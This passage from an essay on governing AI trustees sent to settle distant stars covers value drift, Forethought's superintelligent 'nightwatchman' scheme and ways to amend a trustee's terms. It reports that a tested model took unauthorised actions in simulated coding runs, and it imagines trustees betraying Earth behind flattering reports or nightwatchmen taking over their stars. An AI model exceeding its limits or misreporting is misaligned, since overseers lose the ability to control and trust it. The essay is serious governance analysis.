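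If the institution has several parts, it is better, according to the paper, for one central source to interpret the goal than for each part to do so separately, because slightly different interpretations could cause conflict. The paper adds that the speed of light limits how far this can work. Trustees at stars 100 light-years apart would have to interpret the mandate for themselves and compare results later. The paper identifies no obstacle to independent interpretation, even for colonies that have permanently lost contact. Each could carry the same stable values and a procedure, agreed in advance, for settling differences if two colonies ever met.

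An institution that feared drift above all could refuse to consider anything that might cause it. It could build weak AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep them from its other systems, or it could ban work in philosophy. At the extreme, it could stop all technological progress so that no new dilemmas arose. These measures would not suit a trustee that has to develop an unfamiliar star system. It might reasonably avoid speculative philosophy, but it would still face situations it had not expected.

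### Criticism of the paper

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the paper, described how a civilisation could follow its stated goal and still go wrong. Suppose it has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a new way of arranging matter that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument is persuasive only because of a flaw in how all the civilisation's AI systems reason, and the new arrangement produces something else.

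As in the voting example, the copies share a flaw, so each would find the argument convincing and vote in favour. Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter to catch every argument of this kind. Finnveden broadly agreed. He suggested that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many different people and AI systems review it, and he guessed that a competent civilisation aiming for the truth would usually succeed. He said that one that would rather not think about its values could be "unreasonably conservative", giving most AI systems narrow jobs and letting none of them do anything like ethics, though this seemed to him a bad idea.

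Riedel pointed out that the paper mostly argues that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. Dai questioned how useful that conclusion was on its own. If the only reliable method of lock-in lost 99% of the universe's potential value, that loss would be more important to know about. He thought it would be hard to stop philosophy without also stopping technology, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

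A trust for people on Earth can tolerate more inefficiency than Dai's example suggests. Even 1% of a star's output is far more than Earth needs, so founders who care mainly about supporting people there can accept a very cautious and inefficient trustee. Dai's objection is much stronger if the founders want to make the best possible use of distant space.

The philosopher Michael Plant saw a tension between the paper's view that people will be able to align AI and the common fear that they will fail. Finnveden replied that the two are compatible. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, thinks alignment is possible in principle and that the danger is having to get it right quickly on the first attempt. The paper's argument also requires only an easier version of alignment, because the institution it describes could use AI of roughly human ability and could work slowly by banning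 unsafe competitors.

The founders of a trust could also take their time, since they would lose little by waiting, but only if nobody else launched first. A trustee would lose some of this advantage if it had to match the fastest rival, as the strategy-stealing argument assumes.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the argument about preserving information solid. They are less sure that an institution could prevent drift, because they cannot show that they have found every possible cause, but they think it more likely than not that it could. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing. A trustee that settles a new star would not have that safeguard.

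### Where alignment stands in late 2026

Leading AI systems do not yet reliably stay within the limits their developers set. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company supplements its alignment work with isolated test environments, monitoring and safeguards that block certain actions, and guards against misalignment even in the models it releases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of its model GPT-6.1 Terra. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 公示 GPT-6.1 Terra 安全测试*, Terra took unauthorised actions in 11 of 80 runs (13.75%) of a simulated coding task with other AI agents, compared with 1.25% for the related GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI cautions that results in simulation may not match real use. These reports are good evidence against entrusting a star to any present system, but weak evidence about what developers could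 build after decades or centuries of further work. Even a perfect score on such tests would not establish that a system would stay faithful for a thousand years, because each test covers only a short task.

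## Who would police the trustees, and who could change their terms?

No test before launch can guarantee how a trustee will behave for a thousand years, so the founders may want something at the star that could stop it. The most detailed proposal is the nightwatchman scheme that Forethought published in August 2026. The name comes from philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people against attack. Forethought thinks settled space will need something similar, but no central government could provide it.

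### Why punishment from afar fails

Forethought wants nightwatchmen to prevent violations on the spot, partly because news travels slowly. Another reason is that the neighbours of a conquered galaxy would each have reason to strengthen their own defences and leave punishment to the others, since it would be difficult and take many resources. Even settlements only 10 light-years apart, which would hear of an attack within a decade, might each prefer that somebody else respond.

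Forethought also cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, the time a nineteenth-century ship needed to sail from England to Australia. A message to Proxima Centauri would take 17 times as long. Forethought does not know how quickly control weakens as the delay grows.

If a settled star is much easier to defend than to conquer, most settlements could live safely beside a bad neighbour. Forethought identifies three harms that good defences would not prevent:

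- Settlers might race to claim everything first, burning up stars to launch more and faster probes.
- A reckless settlement might destroy everyone else. The leading example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy all particles in its path. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of a 25% chance that a very advanced civilisation could trigger it deliberately.
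- A cruel settlement might create vast numbers of suffering minds behind defences that nobody could break.

Forethought considers it a statistical certainty that some settlement would eventually do such things. Suppose people settle a billion galaxies, with a million star systems in each, and every system has a one-in-a-trillion chance of going badly wrong during its history. About 1,000 systems would then go wrong. To expect fewer than one failure, people would need to get each system's chance below one in a thousand trillion. A civilisation with only 100 systems could tolerate a much higher risk in each, since a one-in-10,000 chance per system would mean only about a 1% chance of any failure.

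Forethought acknowledges that vacuum decay is an exception, because physics may not allow anyone to trigger it. If triggering it is impossible, more settlements would not make it more likely.

### What the nightwatchman would do

Forethought would require every probe leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent nightwatchman. The nightwatchman would stop settlers from seizing other people's property, endangering the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale, and would enforce any agreed limits on racing. It might also collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research or defence against aliens. Settlers would decide everything else for themselves. Forethought would exempt very slow probes and those that could not copy themselves, so a simple scientific probe could fly without a nightwatchman, but a trustee sent to build a whole industry would need one.

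To enforce the rules, the nightwatchman would have to be stronger than everyone else at the star combined. It would monitor the growth of industry and make sure that any new superintelligence either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. An early lead would not be enough. If the nightwatchman began ten times as strong as the rest of the colony but never grew stronger, and the colony's strength doubled every year, the colony would catch up in less than three and a half years.

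The nightwatchman would therefore have to hold the colony back or grow along with it. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar guardian for Earth, which would preferably keep improving itself so that other AI systems could become more capable without threatening it. But each improvement might change the guardian's goals, just as learning might change a trustee's.

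The nightwatchman would let settlers launch new probes only with a copy of itself aboard. Forethought warns against sending probes first and nightwatchmen later, because the nightwatchmen might never catch up. If an unpoliced probe leaves at 90% of the speed of light and a nightwatchman follows 100 years later at 99%, the chase takes 1,000 years and ends 990 light-years from home. If both fly at the same speed, the nightwatchman reaches every star 100 years after the probe.

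Settlers could also ask nightwatchmen to enforce contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl lives on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to devote some of his resources to hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and in return Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. Earl has trouble checking that Andy has kept his promise, because computers running copies of Earl would probably look the same from space as computers running hedonium. If Andy cheats, he gains two million years' worth of hedonium before Earl finds out. The news might take even longer to reach Andy's other trading partners.

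If each galaxy had a nightwatchman, one could inspect Andy's computers and make him keep his promise, and the other could do the same for Earl. Neither man would have to rely on news from the other's galaxy. But Earl would have to trust that the nightwatchman in Andromeda still worked as its designers intended.

Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could eventually switch themselves off, once people had settled every star they could reach. Ideally, they would also wait until cosmic expansion had moved the galaxies so far apart that vacuum decay in one could no longer spread to the others. Most people who ever live might live after that point, in which case only a small fraction would have lived under surveillance. Forethought concedes that switching off would leave nobody to prevent mass suffering.

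It would also leave the Local Group at risk, because gravity will hold its galaxies together. However long people there waited, a disaster at one star could still reach the others. The nightwatchmen nearest to Earth would have to stay on permanently, or people there would have to accept the risk.

### Forethought's objections to its own scheme

Forethought's worry about locking in bad rules is a reason to keep the code short and easy to change, but someone would find a way around a code that covered too little or rewrite one that was too easy to change.

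Identical nightwatchmen could also share a flaw, and each would have the power to take over its star. Using different designs would limit the damage from any one flaw but make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. Suppose each design independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design everywhere, there is a 1% chance that every settlement is in danger. With ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the settlements, there is almost a 10% chance that some settlements are in danger, but usually only a tenth of them. Variety is therefore better if a flawed nightwatchman could at worst tyrannise its own star, but worse if a single failure could let someone destroy the universe.

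Surveillance is the third objection. A nightwatchman might have to inspect every large factory at its star and audit how people used their computers, which some would see as incompatible with freedom or privacy. One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggested that AI inspectors could partly remedy this, because people could wipe an AI's memory of everything except its official report, while a human searching for weapons cannot forget what else he sees. Another replied that once governments could search anywhere, they would be tempted to use that power for other purposes.

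Forethought would not trust any current government with such technology, because a government could use it against dissidents. It expects people will eventually be able to build AI systems with precise and provable limits, and it supports the scheme only with strong guarantees of this kind. That condition is demanding, because today's leading models still exceed their limits in tests.

One commenter on the Earth-based proposal asked who would watch the night-watchman. Its author suggests dividing the work among three AI systems. One would choose an action, another would check that it was within the rules, and the third would carry it out. At a distant star, this would help only if the three did not share a flaw and the system with the weapons could not ignore the other two.

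### What a nightwatchman would add to a trust

A nightwatchman would protect Earth and other settlements from a trustee that attacked them or launched unauthorised probes, but it would do much less for the trust's beneficiaries. Suppose a trustee stopped working for people on Earth and used its star to calculate the digits of pi. It would have betrayed them, but it would not have invaded anyone, endangered the universe or made anyone suffer, so the nightwatchman might have no reason to act.

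The answer could depend on the law of trusts. If people on Earth merely hoped to benefit from the star, the trustee would only have broken a promise. But if they owned part of it, as beneficiaries own trust property in common-law countries, the trustee would have taken their property, and a nightwatchman that protected property would have to intervene. The founders would need to write this kind of ownership into the universal code, because a rule against seizing a neighbour's star would not clearly cover it.

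They could also use Forethought's option of enforceable contracts and have the nightwatchman enforce the whole mandate. But the nightwatchman would then have to judge what benefited people on Earth, which would widen its narrow remit and make it a second trustee with more power than the first.

A better compromise would be for the nightwatchman to enforce only terms it could check by measurement. The trustee might have to send full accounts every year, keep its receiver pointed at Earth, set aside 1% of its energy for the beneficiaries and leave certain planets alone. A trustee could obey all these terms and still serve people badly, but it could not hide its accounts or stop listening. This would restore some of the accountability that distance removes, if the nightwatchman were reliable and independent of the trustee.

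### Three ways to change the terms

Founders also have to decide whether anyone may change the terms after launch, and how. The simplest option is to forbid changes. The trustee would then settle doubts about the original terms by consulting the version of itself from launch, which Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on what the US Constitution means. This would prevent anyone from corrupting the terms through amendments, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting mistakes in them.

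Founders could instead let people vote on changes. In Forethought's scheme, if everyone voted for a new prohibition, nightwatchmen everywhere would adopt it. That would be slow if "everyone" included the settlers. If people lived throughout our galaxy, the farthest might be 75,000 light-years from Earth. A proposal would take 75,000 years to reach them, their votes would take as long to return, and the result would take another 75,000 years to arrive, so one amendment would take 225,000 years. If only people on Earth voted, the result would reach the farthest settlers in 75,000 years, but the settlers would have no say.

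Updates would also stop reaching the most distant settlements as the universe expanded, and the last terms to arrive there would become permanent. Forethought does not expect to need updates about new ways of destroying the universe, because scientists will probably have discovered any that are possible before settlement begins. It seems more likely that the terms would need amending because moral views had changed.

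A third option is coherent extrapolated volition, which some of AI 2040's commenters preferred. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces it with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

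Yudkowsky would have an AI system work out what all humanity would want if people knew more, could think faster, had become the people they hope to be and had spent longer developing together. The system would act only where these wishes were coherent, meaning that many of them strongly agreed and few strongly conflicted. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

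Yudkowsky describes three ways such a forecast can go wrong. The outcome may be unpredictable (spread), a person's wishes may contradict one another (muddle), or the improved person may want something the present person finds incomprehensible (distance). He would therefore have the system require much stronger evidence to act in people's name than to hold back. If our far wiser descendants would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody now understands, the system should not fill the world with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake that already exists.

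The following table shows how a trustee under each arrangement would respond to three emergencies.

| Emergency | Fixed terms | Updates voted on Earth | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usurpers send properly signed orders | Ignores them, and would also ignore a rightful government | Obeys them, unless the terms contain other safeguards | Refuses if people would reject the orders on reflection |
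| Two authorities send conflicting orders | Ignores both | Needs a rule for choosing between them | Acts only where people's considered wishes agree |
| Earth falls silent | Carries on as before | Carries on under the last valid terms | Relies on increasingly old knowledge of people, and stops if it becomes too uncertain |

### If usurpers send signed orders

Suppose a group of officers overthrows the government on Earth, seizes its secret keys and orders the trustee to work only for them. Governments would probably authenticate their orders with digital signatures. A valid signature shows that the sender held a particular secret key and that nobody altered the message on the way, but not that the sender had any right to the key. The officers' order would therefore pass every technical check.

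Anthropic, an AI company, has addressed a small version of this problem in the constitution for its AI system, Claude. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes". A trustee with a similar rule would not have to obey whoever held the keys. But it would have to judge which government was legitimate from century-old news, some of it written by the officers.

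Yudkowsky's approach avoids that question, because the trustee would treat the order only as evidence of what some people wanted. It would probably refuse to serve the officers, but it could refuse a lawful government on the same grounds if it believed that people would come to regret the government's order. Yudkowsky thinks a person should not overrule a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people predict one another's wishes badly and are too eager to interfere. But he thinks AI systems need different precautions. If the founders disagree with him, they could let the trustee overrule an order only when the people who sent it would readily accept its reasons.

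With voted updates, the founders could guard against a coup by dividing the power to sign amendments. Suppose ten institutions hold one key each, and an amendment needs signatures from several of them. In the table, each institution has a 20% chance of falling under the officers' control. In a separate calculation, each has a 20% chance of disappearing over the centuries, along with its key.

| Signatures needed | Chance that the officers can amend the terms | Chance that too few institutions survive to amend them |
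|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| 7 of 10 | 0.09% | 12% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.0004% | 62% |

A stricter rule protects better against usurpers but makes the terms more likely to become permanent by accident. The figures also assume that each institution falls or survives independently of the others. A real coup might capture most of them at once, so spreading the keys among rival countries or settlements on other worlds would help.

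The founders could also make every amendment wait before it took effect. Suppose the waiting period is w years and the star is d light-years away. An order sent in year 0 arrives in year d and takes effect in year d + w. A cancellation sent in year t arrives in year d + t. It is in time if:

d + t is less than d + w

The distance cancels out, so the only condition is that t is less than w. A waiting period of 50 years therefore gives people on Earth 50 years to remove the officers and cancel their order, whether the trustee is four light-years away or 4,000. To make this easier, the terms could let four institutions cancel an amendment that needed seven signatures to pass. Between distant galaxies, cosmic expansion would increase the gap between the two messages, so the waiting period would have to be longer. Near the limit of contact, the cancellation might never arrive, even if the order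 did.

Keys also grow weaker with age. A large enough quantum computer could break the signature methods most widely used today, and over centuries mathematicians might break their replacements. A rival settlement near the trustee could then forge orders from Earth. People on Earth would have to send new methods well before the old ones failed, because the trustee could trust an order to switch only while the method used to sign it was still secure.

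### If two authorities disagree

Suppose Earth has split into two alliances that each claim to be the founders' rightful heir. One orders the trustee to dismantle a planet for materials, and the other orders it to preserve the planet.

If trustees obeyed whichever order arrived first, they might end up on opposite sides of a war. Suppose one authority is on Earth, the other has moved to Proxima Centauri, and both send orders at the same time. A trustee beyond Proxima would hear from Proxima first, while one in the opposite direction from Earth would hear from Earth first. Obeying the most recent order would be no better, because each authority would keep sending new ones.

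*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests two ways to settle unclear cases. The guardian could simulate an agreed panel of people and follow their decision, or it could work out a fair bargain between the powers, weighted by their strength. A remote trustee could use the panel more easily, because it could take a description of its members with it. A bargain based on strength would reward whichever alliance was stronger a century earlier, and might encourage both alliances to arm themselves.

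Under the essay's proposal, the world's major powers could amend the guardian's duties by consensus, but the rules would not name those powers, because the United States and China may no longer be important in 100 years. Over interstellar timescales, the founders would have even more reason to avoid names. They could instead define an authority by how people choose it, though rival governments would then argue over which of them met the definition.

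Under Yudkowsky's approach, the trustee would base its decision on what the people both governments claim to represent would want, rather than on the governments' orders. If one side was mistaken about the planet, the trustee might find that nearly everyone would agree once they knew the facts. If they would still disagree, it should keep the options open and wait. In practice it would preserve the planet, since it could dismantle it later but could not restore it. The founders could write the same preference for reversible choices into either of the other arrangements, to apply when valid orders conflict.

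### If Earth falls silent

Silence from Earth would be hard to interpret. People there might be dead, or they might have lost interest, lost the transmitter or fallen under a government that forbids contact. The trustee's own receiver might have failed, or a hostile neighbour might be blocking the signal. A trustee 100 light-years away could send a probe back to look, but at a tenth of the speed of light the probe would take 1,100 years to arrive and report.

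British prime ministers prepare for a similar situation when they take office. Each writes identical letters to the commanders of the country's four nuclear missile submarines, with orders to follow if an enemy attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed on board, and officials destroy them unread when a new prime minister takes over. The founders of a trust could leave comparable instructions, but the trustee might have to follow them for millions of years rather than a single war. The founders would need to specify how long the trustee should wait, who should benefit if nobody on Earth survived, and whether anyone else should inherit the power to amend the terms.

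The last of these could be dangerous. If the power passed to a neighbouring settlement after 500 years of silence, that settlement would have a reason to jam Earth's signals for 500 years. It would be safer to suspend the power until contact with Earth resumed, though a serious mistake in the trustee's terms might then go uncorrected.

A trustee guided by extrapolated volition could act without orders from a silent Earth, but it would still need to know about the people whose wishes it was extrapolating. Yudkowsky imagines an AI system with a readout or an approximate model of each person's mind. A remote trustee's forecasts would become less certain with every century of silence. After 1,000 years, its models would describe people who had probably died, and it would know nothing about their descendants.

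Yudkowsky's rule for an early version of the system is that when it becomes too uncertain, it should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely instead of guessing. A remote trustee would have no programmer to ask. Shutting down might be acceptable at an empty star, but not if settlers depended on the trustee for air and power, or if a hostile neighbour was waiting to move in.

Forethought's advice to make new arrangements temporary suggests another safeguard, letting the terms expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. People on Earth could send a distant trustee a renewal every 19 years without waiting for its reports. But if the whole mandate expired when renewals stopped arriving, the trustee would have no duties left. The founders could instead let only its more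 dangerous permissions expire, such as those to launch probes or dismantle planets, and keep its duties and prohibitions in force.

The same distinction could apply to amendments. If orders to stop needed fewer signatures than orders to act, usurpers might be able to halt the trustee's work but not use the trustee for their own purposes. This follows Yudkowsky's preference for listening more readily to a "no" than to a "yes". The rule would need exceptions, because an order to stop could also do great harm, for example if it told the trustee to stop defending its settlers.

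People might also catch mistakes in an amendment by consulting the trustee before sending it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi makes a similar proposal for that document, which Anthropic expects to revise as its understanding improves. He wants the company to promise to consult a named staff member and the latest Claude model before every change, and to say so publicly if it overrules them. A trustee 100 light-years away could not reply in time, but the founders could consult a copy kept on Earth.

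### The case for waiting

Changing the terms is slow and risky in all these arrangements, so the founders have good reason to get them right before launch. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, would work out what it wanted from the future before doing anything irreversible.

*The most important thing we'll ever do* uses history to argue for waiting. Almost every society so far has made serious moral errors, such as keeping slaves and oppressing women, so ours is probably making some too. If people settled space now, they might copy those errors across the universe, and vast numbers of digital minds would have to live with them. A trustee that faithfully followed its founders would make this worse by preserving their errors.

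The first division of space could also last. Forethought argues that if settled stars are very easy to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Some owners might sell or give away their stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. The essay estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid AI progress, will start within ten years. If that is right, governments may have little time to agree on a delay.

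Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests several forms a delay could take. Governments could ban certain uses of space resources, require international approval for them, sign non-binding agreements or just encourage restraint. The limits could take effect only when needed, for instance once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. A clause in a new treaty or law could also make travel beyond the solar system, or any claim to resources there, conditional on international agreement. Another version would allow only missions that inspectors had verified as scientific.

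Forethought thinks such a clause would face little opposition today. Governments regard rapid expansion into space as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years, so few of them care about the subject. For the same reason, they do not discuss larger proposals seriously.

Making the limits temporary could help governments agree to them. Countries set up Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these came into force four years later. Forethought reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

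### What waiting would cost

The few galaxies that slip out of reach each year are a minor loss, but something worse could happen while people wait. If everyone stayed in the solar system, one catastrophe there could end humanity. The period of reflection could also go badly, if a government controlled what people were allowed to conclude or if the debate never ended.

Some people might not want it to end. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* points out that negotiations depend heavily on what happens if they fail. If nobody could settle space until everyone agreed, any power content to stay at home could refuse to agree until it got what it wanted. A deadline would weaken that threat, but give the strongest power a reason to wait it out and then take what it liked.

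Enforcement is a bigger problem. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that a serious delay may need more international agreement than is feasible, because companies want profits from space and governments fear that rivals will dominate it. Countries can sometimes sustain an agreement by answering each violation with one of their own. That could work for rockets and factories, which take years to build and are visible to rivals, but not for an interstellar probe, because once launched it could not be recalled and later probes might never overtake it.

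*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes giving the Earth-based guardian the job of stopping such launches. It compares an early claim to distant space to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gave up its parts of Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody would accept that treaty now, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations or understand what they were giving away.

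A commenter thought this precaution unnecessary because later powers would ignore such a claim, as most of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly discovered lands between Spain and Portugal. That argument works well against a claim on paper, but not against a probe that already controls a star and can defend it.

Another commenter objected that a guardian able to keep everyone out of space would need to monitor AI development everywhere and hold a monopoly on force, which is alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. People could end up accepting a permanent ruler on Earth to avoid a hasty decision about distant space. A delay that relied on treaties and inspections would carry less of that risk but would be easier to break.

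80,000 Hours also recommends that governments start deciding now how to allocate property in space, settle disputes over it and restrict weapons there. Such rules would help even if the delay failed, because the founders of a hurried mission would at least have terms to give their trustee.

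## Does being represented in space count as taking part in settling it?

Even with fair terms and a faithful trustee, people on Earth might feel that machines had settled space without them. Giulio Prisco, who writes about space and AI, considers himself too old to join even the first settlements in the solar system, but he would identify with younger people there and think of himself as taking part through them. His 2025 Mindplex essay, *Should we still want biological space colonists?*, argues that if AI robots are persons, he should be able to identify with them too, and that "we'll be there through them."

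Football supporters also identify with their team and say "we won", though they know they did not play. Whether people on Earth would be more than supporters depends on what "taking part" means. It can mean at least four things:

- having one's interests served, so that the settlement makes one better off;
- having a say, which means some power over what happens there;
- contributing causally, so that the settlement exists or takes its form partly because of what one did;
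- experiencing the result, by going there or at least by seeing and hearing what happens.

A person can have a large share of the resources in space and almost no say in how they are managed. If eight billion people divided the output of a star like the Sun equally, each would get more than 2,000 times the power that all of humanity uses today, but if they managed the star by majority vote, each would have only one vote in eight billion.

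### Rovers, shareholders and voters abroad

Taxpayers pay for Mars rovers and can look at the photographs, but they have almost no influence over where a rover goes. The engineers and scientists who plan its route study the latest pictures and choose the next drive. It would be odd to deny that they have taken part in exploring Mars, although none of them has been there.

An absentee shareholder receives dividends and can vote at a company's annual meeting without ever going near the company. She may have contributed very little to it, because buying shares from another investor gives the company no new money. A voter who lives abroad, by contrast, helps to choose a government, but most of its decisions will affect other people.

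The founders of a settlement too far away for its signals ever to reach Earth would have caused everything there and written its rules, but they would never learn what happened there. They would be like someone who leaves money in her will to a school that opens after her death.

| Person | Interests served | A say | Causal contribution | Experience of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer who follows a Mars rover | Slightly, through new knowledge | Almost none | Yes, through taxes | Yes, in photographs |
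| Absentee shareholder | Yes, through dividends | Yes, in proportion to her shares | Only if her money reached the company | Very little |
| Voter abroad | Perhaps, through family or property at home | Yes | Yes, through her vote | Very little |
| Person on Earth with a trustee 100 light-years away | Yes, if the trustee is faithful | Only over matters that can wait | Yes for the founders, little for later generations | Only in reports a century old |
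| Founder of a settlement that can never signal Earth | Only if she cares what happens there for its own sake | Only through orders sent early | Yes | None |

Most people would say that the voter abroad takes part in the election, while the shareholder only owns part of a business, and they would probably say so even if the shareholder gained more. In politics, "taking part" usually means having a say, but in exploration it usually means doing some of the exploring.

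The rover is therefore only a limited precedent for a distant trust. It shows that people can take part in exploring a place without going there, but those who most clearly take part are the ones who see the result of each move and choose the next. At 100 light-years, nobody on Earth could do that job, because each result would take a century to arrive. Everyone would be in the position of the taxpayers who help fund a rover and see its photographs.

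At the July 2025 colloquium where Tipler spoke, the philosopher and jurist Stefano Vaj also reportedly distinguished exploration, which discovers things, from expansion, which extends humanity's footprint. In his view, operating a rover is only exploration, and it lets people on Earth identify with the machine only weakly. This account comes from Turing Church's *Next Terasem Colloquium on December 14* (2025), which gives an AI-generated summary of the talks, edited by Prisco, so the wording may not be Vaj's own.

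Vaj also asked what people want to expand. A machine is no substitute if they want to go themselves, but if they want their culture to spread, AI systems could carry it, provided people regard the systems as their successors. A trustee does not fit either case neatly, because it would expand humanity's presence in space on people's behalf rather than as their successor.

### What kind of representative would a trustee be?

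Pitkin defined representing as making present again, which applies only to people who are literally absent. She recognised that this is paradoxical, because the represented must be present in some sense and also not present. She distinguished four views of how that can happen, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls formalistic, descriptive, symbolic and substantive. An AI trustee could satisfy some of them much better than others.

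The formalistic view concerns how a representative is appointed and how the people represented can hold the representative to account. Founders could authorise a trustee by treaty or vote at launch, but people on Earth could hardly punish or replace it afterwards. This view also sets no standard for conduct in office, so a properly appointed trustee that wasted the star would still formally represent Earth.

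A trustee might even represent Earth without any authorisation. The philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that someone can become an informal representative just because an audience treats them as speaking for a group. If a neighbouring settlement took the trustee's promises to be Earth's, the trustee would gain power to influence dealings between the settlement and Earth, and people on Earth would find out a century later.

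A legislature represents a population descriptively if its members share the population's characteristics or experiences. An AI trustee would be a poor representative in this sense, because it would not age, raise children or depend on Earth's climate. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues that likeness matters more in some situations than in others, including when people distrust their representatives and when they have not yet worked out what their interests are. Both situations could easily arise at a new star, so the trustee's lack of resemblance would be a real disadvantage.

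Salkin thinks it can still be permissible for a representative to be unlike the people represented, if those people need someone to represent them where decisions are made and nobody like them can enter. She has political forums in mind, but a star that no living human can reach is an extreme case of the same problem.

Symbolic representation would be much easier to achieve, since it depends only on whether people accept the representative as standing for them. In *The elephant at Starbase* (2025), also for Mindplex, Prisco imagines looking up at the Moon, knowing that intelligent robots are building things at its south pole, and seeing them as his "representatives and friends in space". Many people might come to feel the same about a trustee, and the Outer Space Treaty already calls astronauts "envoys of mankind". But people could also feel this way about a trustee that had betrayed them,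 if its reports were attractive enough.

On the substantive view, representation depends on what the representative does. In Pitkin's own account, a representative must act in the interest of the people represented and be responsive to them. The representative need not follow their wishes on every occasion, but those wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant", and the people represented should not normally have reason to object to what the representative does in their name.

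An aligned trustee could meet much of this standard, even at a great distance. It could try to predict objections from Earth, explain decisions that people were likely to dislike, and change course if they still objected. But it would respond slowly, and if a decision was irreversible, its response might come too late.

Pitkin also requires a representative to treat the people they represent as capable of action and judgment. A trustee that looked after humans as a zookeeper looks after animals would not be representing them, even if it served their interests. It might keep everyone healthy and rich, but it would treat their opinions only as information about how to keep them content.

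### The case that representation is enough

The trustee's defenders can draw on Burke's theory of representation as well as his remark about distance. He told Bristol's voters that the member they chose was a member of Parliament, not of Bristol, and should serve the good of the whole nation. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, explains that this rests on an unusual idea of interests. Burke thought of a few broad and fairly fixed interests, such as the mercantile and the agricultural, which existed apart from the individuals they affected. Birmingham elected no members, but it had the same trading interest as Bristol, so on this view Bristol's members could also represent Birmingham, an arrangement known as virtual representation.

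If humanity has an objective interest of this kind in distant space, perhaps in survival or in knowledge, a trustee that understood it could represent everyone on Earth without consulting them. Their absence would matter no more than Birmingham's absence from Parliament.

The argument weakens if people define their own interests and change them. Two people could agree on every fact about a star and still disagree about whether to turn it into laboratories or leave it dark. Burke's view also came with a belief that most people could not govern themselves and needed a natural aristocracy to guide them. Someone could reject that belief about human rulers and still hold it about a superintelligence, but would need a separate argument. Even Burke wanted a representative to sacrifice his own rest and pleasure to his constituents' and to stay in the closest communication with them, which would be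 harder for a distant AI trustee than the sacrifice.

Mansbridge offers a more modern defence in *Rethinking Representation* (2003). She describes "gyroscopic" representatives, who are guided by their own principles and common sense, much as a gyroscope keeps its direction without outside help. Voters choose someone who already shares their aims, so they can then leave that person alone. Mansbridge considers this legitimate representation, although it fails the accountability tests that theorists devised for politicians who make and keep promises.

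According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane Mansbridge developed the idea in 2009 into a "selection model", which holds that when principal and agent already want similar things, choosing the agent carefully beforehand is more efficient than monitoring and punishing her later. This model suits interstellar distances better than any other model of representation because the founders could do all the choosing before launch.

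Representatives in this model are still accountable in that they must explain themselves. Mansbridge distinguishes narrative accountability, in which the representative gives reasons and nobody answers, from deliberative accountability, in which both sides ask questions and check that they still agree. Her example of pure narrative accountability is the published opinions of the US Supreme Court. A distant trustee could maintain narrative accountability far more easily than deliberative accountability. People at home would receive no explanations at all from a trustee in the region that can never signal home.

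The selection model still has two weak points when applied to a trust. Mansbridge's model relies mainly on selection but keeps a minor role for sanctions, and people near Earth would have almost no way to sanction a distant trustee. They would also select it only once. Voters who pick a gyroscopic senator can choose again a few years later, while a person born on Earth 800 years after the launch would have a representative chosen by her remote ancestors.

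Prisco goes further than Burke or Mansbridge because he thinks people can participate through machines as well as be represented by them. In another essay for Mindplex, he says that he would participate through descendants who went to space, and that he regards future conscious AIs as descendants. He doesn't think it matters much whether his descendants are organic.

Identifying with the machines can bring real satisfaction, just as parents feel that part of them lives on in their children's achievements. But a woman whose daughter becomes a surgeon has not taken part in surgery, even though she contributed causally to every operation her daughter performs. People can also identify with machines that owe them nothing. Prisco writes in his first essay that the universe belongs to the machines, and he could identify just as warmly with AI systems that owned every star and sent Earth nothing.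 His view makes it easier to accept AI as either a trustee or an independent successor, so it gives no particular reason to want a trust.

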